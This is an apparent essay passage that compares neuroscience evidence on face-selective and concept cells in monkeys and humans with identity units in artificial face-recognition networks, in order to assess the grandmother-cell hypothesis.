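Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, treated each face as a point in a space whose dimensions are facial features, and measured how strongly cells in the face patches of macaques responded to it. The firing rates followed a simple formula, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives as

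r = c · f + c₀

Here r is the cell's response, f is the list of the face's features, and c₀ is a constant. The weights c define the cell's preferred axis, which is a direction in face space. Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* gives the example of a cell whose axis combines nose width and eye size and that doesn't respond to changes in the lips. Suppose this cell fires 20 times a second for an average face, and 5 more times a second for each unit increase in nose width or eye size.

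| Face | Nose width | Eye size | Lip thickness | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| First stranger | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Second stranger | 0 | 2 | −3 | 30 |
| Third stranger | −1 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Caricature of the first | 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

This cell can't be a detector of one person. Three people who look quite different all produce a rate of 30, and a caricature of the first produces a higher rate than the original face. In a space of 50 dimensions, one could change a face in 49 independent directions without affecting the cell. Chang and Tsao tested this by constructing faces that looked drastically different but should have the same effect on a given cell, and the cell responded identically to them. They report that this held even for cells that responded to few faces. Such cells are easy to mistake for detectors, because a cell that fires only above a high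 threshold will respond only to the few faces farthest along its axis.

Together, the cells identify a face. Each firing rate gives one equation in the face's features, and enough equations determine all the features, just as three logits were enough to recover the toy network's embedding. The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* reports that recordings from 205 neurons were enough to reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen.

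Ann's identity unit uses the same formula, w · h + b, so its logit also stays the same when the embedding changes at right angles to its axis. In the toy network, an embedding of (1, 1, 5) would give Ann's unit the same logit of 2 as her own photograph, though Bea's and Cal's units would each reach 6. Training turns Ann's axis so that few photographs of other people lie far along it, and the network compares her logit with the others before naming anybody. An axis code alone therefore doesn't rule out grandmother units. The stronger evidence against them in the face patches is how easily Chang and Tsao could build very different faces that produced the same response in a cell.

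In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reply that researchers had long explained face recognition by populations of cells, and they call the idea of one neuron for one face a straw man. Bowers and a few others do hold a version of that idea, but only for familiar faces. *Temporal multiplexing* notes that earlier work on the axis code had used only unfamiliar faces, so Bowers could fairly add Chang and Tsao's experiment to those he considers the wrong test. When the later study tested familiar faces, cells in face patch AM and two neighbouring regions still responded very differently to different faces. This result is compatible with some specialization, but it falls far short of showing one cell for each familiar person.

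Other recordings suggest that some of these cells respond to parts of a face. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* tested neurons in two anterior patches with photographs of macaques whose eyes, mouths, heads and bodies had been swapped between animals. The neurons responded mostly to single local features and showed little preference for particular combinations. A cell that prefers one monkey's eyes will presumably also respond to those eyes in another monkey's face.

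### A change of code after a tenth of a second

The axis of a monkey's face cell is less fixed than a unit's weight vector. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each. They described each picture by 60 features derived from AlexNet and calculated each cell's axis separately for faces and for objects in successive 20-millisecond windows.

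Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a cell's axes for faces and objects both pointed roughly towards the part of the space where faces lie, so its response indicated how face-like the picture was. At about 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed in less than 20 milliseconds, while the axis for objects stayed the same. In 62% of the cells in face patch ML, the axis for faces reversed direction along the main dimensions. The cells also became sensitive to finer differences between faces, and these later responses allowed a better reconstruction of the face the monkey was seeing.

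AlexNet units and identity units each have one axis by construction. In a monkey, the same high firing rate can indicate a very face-like image at 80 milliseconds and something about the shape of the face at 130. Interpreting a cell by itself, as localists want to do, would therefore require knowing when it fired. Shi and colleagues attribute the switch to connections within ML because it happened later in AM, so AM could not have caused it. Ordinary face classifiers have no such connections, and each unit computes its activation once per photograph.

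### Human visual cortex and the middle layers of VGG-Face

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brain to locate the source of epileptic seizures, and researchers can use the same electrodes to record responses to pictures. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease* describes two such patients, in whom 98% and 87% of the visually responsive neurons in part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, were selective for faces. These neurons respond to faces in general, like the face units of artificial networks.

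Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups*, compared 96 face-selective electrode sites in 33 patients with each layer of VGG-Face. For every pair of faces, they measured the distance between the two patterns of brain activity and the distance between the two patterns in the layer. These distances matched in five intermediate layers, from the fourth pooling step to the fifth, but not in the top layers, where identities separate. The match weakened when they gave the network other views of the same people. They conclude that these brain areas represent how a face looks in a picture more than whose face it is.

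This seems to leave human visual cortex short of an identity layer, with two reservations. The signal at each site combines the activity of many neurons, so a few cells for particular people would hardly affect it. The patients also only had to notice when a picture appeared twice in a row, which they could do without knowing who anybody was. (A network trained on objects instead of faces matched the recordings in a similar way, so the resemblance doesn't depend on learning to name people.)

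### Concept cells

The most famous candidates for grandmother cells come from the medial temporal lobe. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons that each responded to many different pictures of one celebrity, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) calls these neurons concept cells and notes that they can also respond to a person's written and spoken name.

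*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 also responded to the corresponding written name. So only about 27% of these units could qualify as grandmother cells by Roy's strictest definition, and even that is based on the few things the patients saw.

Quian Quiroga has never claimed that they are. In 2008, he and his colleagues argued that the cells form a sparse code, in which each thing activates a small share of the cells and each cell responds to a small share of things. Numbers from a more recent study can illustrate their point about sampling. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed patients ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities and analysed 1,577 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus. Suppose a patient can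 recognize 10,000 people, places and things, and each neuron responds to just one of them. Even if every recorded neuron were a concept cell, only about 8 (1,577 × 50 / 10,000) should respond to any of the celebrities. Having many neurons for each thing would not change this figure.

Cao and colleagues found 155 neurons that distinguished between the celebrities and responded unusually strongly to at least one. Their test had a 5% error rate, so chance could account for up to 79 of them, but the remaining 76 or more are still about ten times the estimate. The 10,000 figure is only a guess, and the brain might devote extra cells to famous faces. Even so, it would be a remarkable coincidence if researchers kept finding cells for exactly the people whose pictures they showed.

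When a concept cell responds to more than one thing, the patient's experience often links them. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both fought Rocky in the films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Bowers allows a grandmother cell to respond weakly to similar things, and he might also allow weak responses to associated things if one person clearly produced the strongest response.

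That defence is harder to make if the cell's preference can change. In an experiment that Arruda and Quian Quiroga review, patients learned to associate a picture that activated a neuron with one that didn't, and the neuron soon began to respond to both. If the second picture merely reminded the patient of the first, the neuron should respond to it later than to the first. In about half the cases, the researchers couldn't distinguish the two response times, which suggests that the neuron's tuning had changed.

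Concept cells do have one property that localists would hope for, a response to a person or place that stays much the same across contexts. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), patients learned two stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that had responded to that person or place, 97% responded alike in both stories during learning, and 100% did during recall. From all the neurons together, the researchers could decode who or what the story was about but not which story it was.

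### Neurons that respond to lookalikes

Of the 155 neurons that Cao and colleagues identified, 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to several, with an average of about 2.5. To see what these celebrities had in common, the researchers ran the photographs through VGG-Face and arranged them on a two-dimensional map, placing photographs close together if they produced similar activity in a given layer. For 42 of the 102 neurons, the celebrities each one responded to all fell within one region of the map for at least one layer. Each region covered 2% to 10% of the map, and the people in it shared features such as skin tone and eye shape.

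Such regions appeared only with the later stages of VGG-Face, from the last pooling step to the identity layer. So the medial temporal lobe seems to resemble a later part of the network than the visual areas that Grossman and colleagues studied do. Cao and colleagues also tested for axis codes and found no more than expected by chance. Human visual areas do have axis codes, at least for objects. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* found them at 41% of recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right.

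An identity unit can behave like a region cell if the network fixes the length of every embedding, as ArcFace does. All embeddings then lie on a sphere, and a unit that responds only above a threshold responds to a round patch of it. If the threshold is high, the patch around Ann's weight vector contains little besides photographs of Ann. Lowering the threshold adds her lookalikes, and the unit would then count as one of the neurons that Cao and colleagues found to respond to several similar people.

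Cao and colleagues propose that the brain builds cells for individual people from cells for regions. The timing is consistent with this, since neurons for several lookalikes began to respond after 264 milliseconds, those for people linked by a concept after 387, and those for a single person after 438. But the order of responses doesn't show that one group drives the next.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga doubt that the regions are real. Each picture appeared only once and the threshold for counting a response was low, so they argue that many responses may be due to chance. They also consider the regions' shapes arbitrary, since many faces inside them drew weak responses and many outside drew strong ones. They think the patients' knowledge of the celebrities could explain the results, and that 438 milliseconds is too late for visual perception.

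Each celebrity appeared in ten pictures, so the evidence that a neuron preferred a person didn't rest on a single trial. The 438-millisecond figure is for neurons that preferred a single person, and Cao and colleagues never claimed that those were purely visual. Their best answer to these objections is an experiment with photographs of people the patients knew nothing about. For 26 neurons, some of these strangers fell within the region that the celebrities had defined, and the neurons responded more to them than to the other strangers. The difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Visual resemblance probably explains part of what these cells do, but the regions predict their responses only loosely.

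### Leaving selective cells out of an analysis

None of these recordings shows whether recognition depends on the cells. Thomas and French argue that it doesn't, and they base much of their argument on a 2002 study by Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels. That study used recordings from 219 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys that had learned to tell pictures of trees from other pictures. A Kohonen network, a program that groups similar patterns, used the neurons' firing rates to classify what the monkey had seen as a tree or not a tree, and was correct in 83% of cases.

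Leaving out the 57 category-selective neurons, which responded only to trees or only to other things, made no significant difference to the result. Leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both categories but preferred one made the result much worse.

The selective cells were not very good grandmother cells for trees, though, because none of them responded to every picture in its preferred category. On a measure of the share of pictures that activate a cell, they averaged 0.15, against 0.37 for all the neurons recorded. A cell that does not respond to most pictures of trees has no positive selectivity by Bowers's measure, since its weakest response to a tree is no response. It is also of limited use to a program that has to sort all the tree pictures.

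More importantly, the researchers removed cells from an analysis, not from a brain. The same procedure would be misleading for the toy network. Suppose somebody records its three embedding units and three identity units, then leaves Ann's identity unit out of the data. A program can still tell Ann, Bea and Cal apart perfectly using the other five units, although the network itself can't name Ann without the missing one. The tree study shows that the information was available without the selective neurons, but not which neurons the monkeys used.

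### Patients who lose a category but never one person

Brain damage removes cells, but Thomas and French found no patient who had lost just one familiar thing, either in a review of 79 patients that they cite or elsewhere. The patients in the review had lost their knowledge of some category of things. Most had trouble with living things and a few with man-made objects, and some had more trouble with fruit and vegetables than with animals, or the reverse. People with prosopagnosia can't recognize faces, including familiar ones.

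Thomas and French respond to the objection that strokes are too large, and the cells that respond to one person too scattered, for such a loss to occur. They argue that Alzheimer's disease begins with much smaller areas of damage, so it should sometimes produce such a loss at an early stage. They add that neurons with similar preferences tend to lie together, in columns that run through the cortex, so the cells that respond to one person are unlikely to be far apart.

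The argument from columns is weaker for the cells that look most like grandmother cells. According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things. A small injury there would remove only a few of the cells for each of many people, and the patient might notice nothing. Even in the visual cortex, a column of cells with similar preferences would presumably respond to several people who look alike, so losing it would not affect recognition of the grandmother alone. A patient who could no longer recognise his grandmother could also relearn her face at her next visit, so the deficit might be gone before a neurologist tested him.

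In the 1950s, surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain in a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories of events, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that he performed much like other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. Concept cells in the hippocampus therefore seem to matter more for remembering people than for seeing who they are. However, *Theta synchronization coordinates ventral temporal and medial temporal coding* links trouble recognizing familiar faces to damage in both the visual areas and the medial temporal lobe, so the division isn't clean.

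### Stimulating face cells

Researchers can also activate cells to test whether they affect behaviour. Afraz and colleagues (2006) passed small currents through face-selective sites in monkeys judging whether noisy pictures showed a face, and the monkeys chose "face" more often. Moeller and colleagues (2017) found that stimulating face patches distorted the monkeys' perception of faces but left their perception of many other objects unaffected. Shi and colleagues count such distortions among the evidence that face patches have a special role in seeing faces.

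These experiments make it hard to argue that selective cells have no causal role, at least as a group. But the current spreads to many cells around the electrode, and cells that respond to faces in general are not grandmother cells. To test a concept cell in the same way, an experimenter would have to activate it alone and ask whether the patient thinks of Jennifer Aniston. A standard electrode could not give a clear answer in the medial temporal lobe, because its current would also reach neighbouring cells that respond to unrelated people and places.

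### What feedback would let an identity unit do

Recording from a neuron shows when it fires but not where its signals go, so it can't distinguish a cell whose output goes nowhere from one that all recognition of a person must pass through. We know the wiring of a face classifier, so neither this uncertainty nor the absence of patients who have lost the ability to recognize one particular person bears on Ann's unit.

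The brain results are more useful for showing what else a selective cell might do. Concept cells fire when patients recall a person without seeing a picture. Arruda and Quian Quiroga suggest that these cells act as pointers, which carry no visual detail but lead back to the detail stored across the cortex. Ann's unit can't do this in a plain classifier because its signal never returns to the layers below.

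An engineer could add the missing connections. If the toy network sent each identity unit's activity back to the embedding through the same weights, setting only Ann's unit to 1 would produce (1, 1, 0), the same embedding her photograph produces. In a network trained like ArcFace, the result would lie close to the average direction of her embeddings. The unit could then recreate a description of Ann's face without a photograph, and deleting the unit would remove that ability along with her name.
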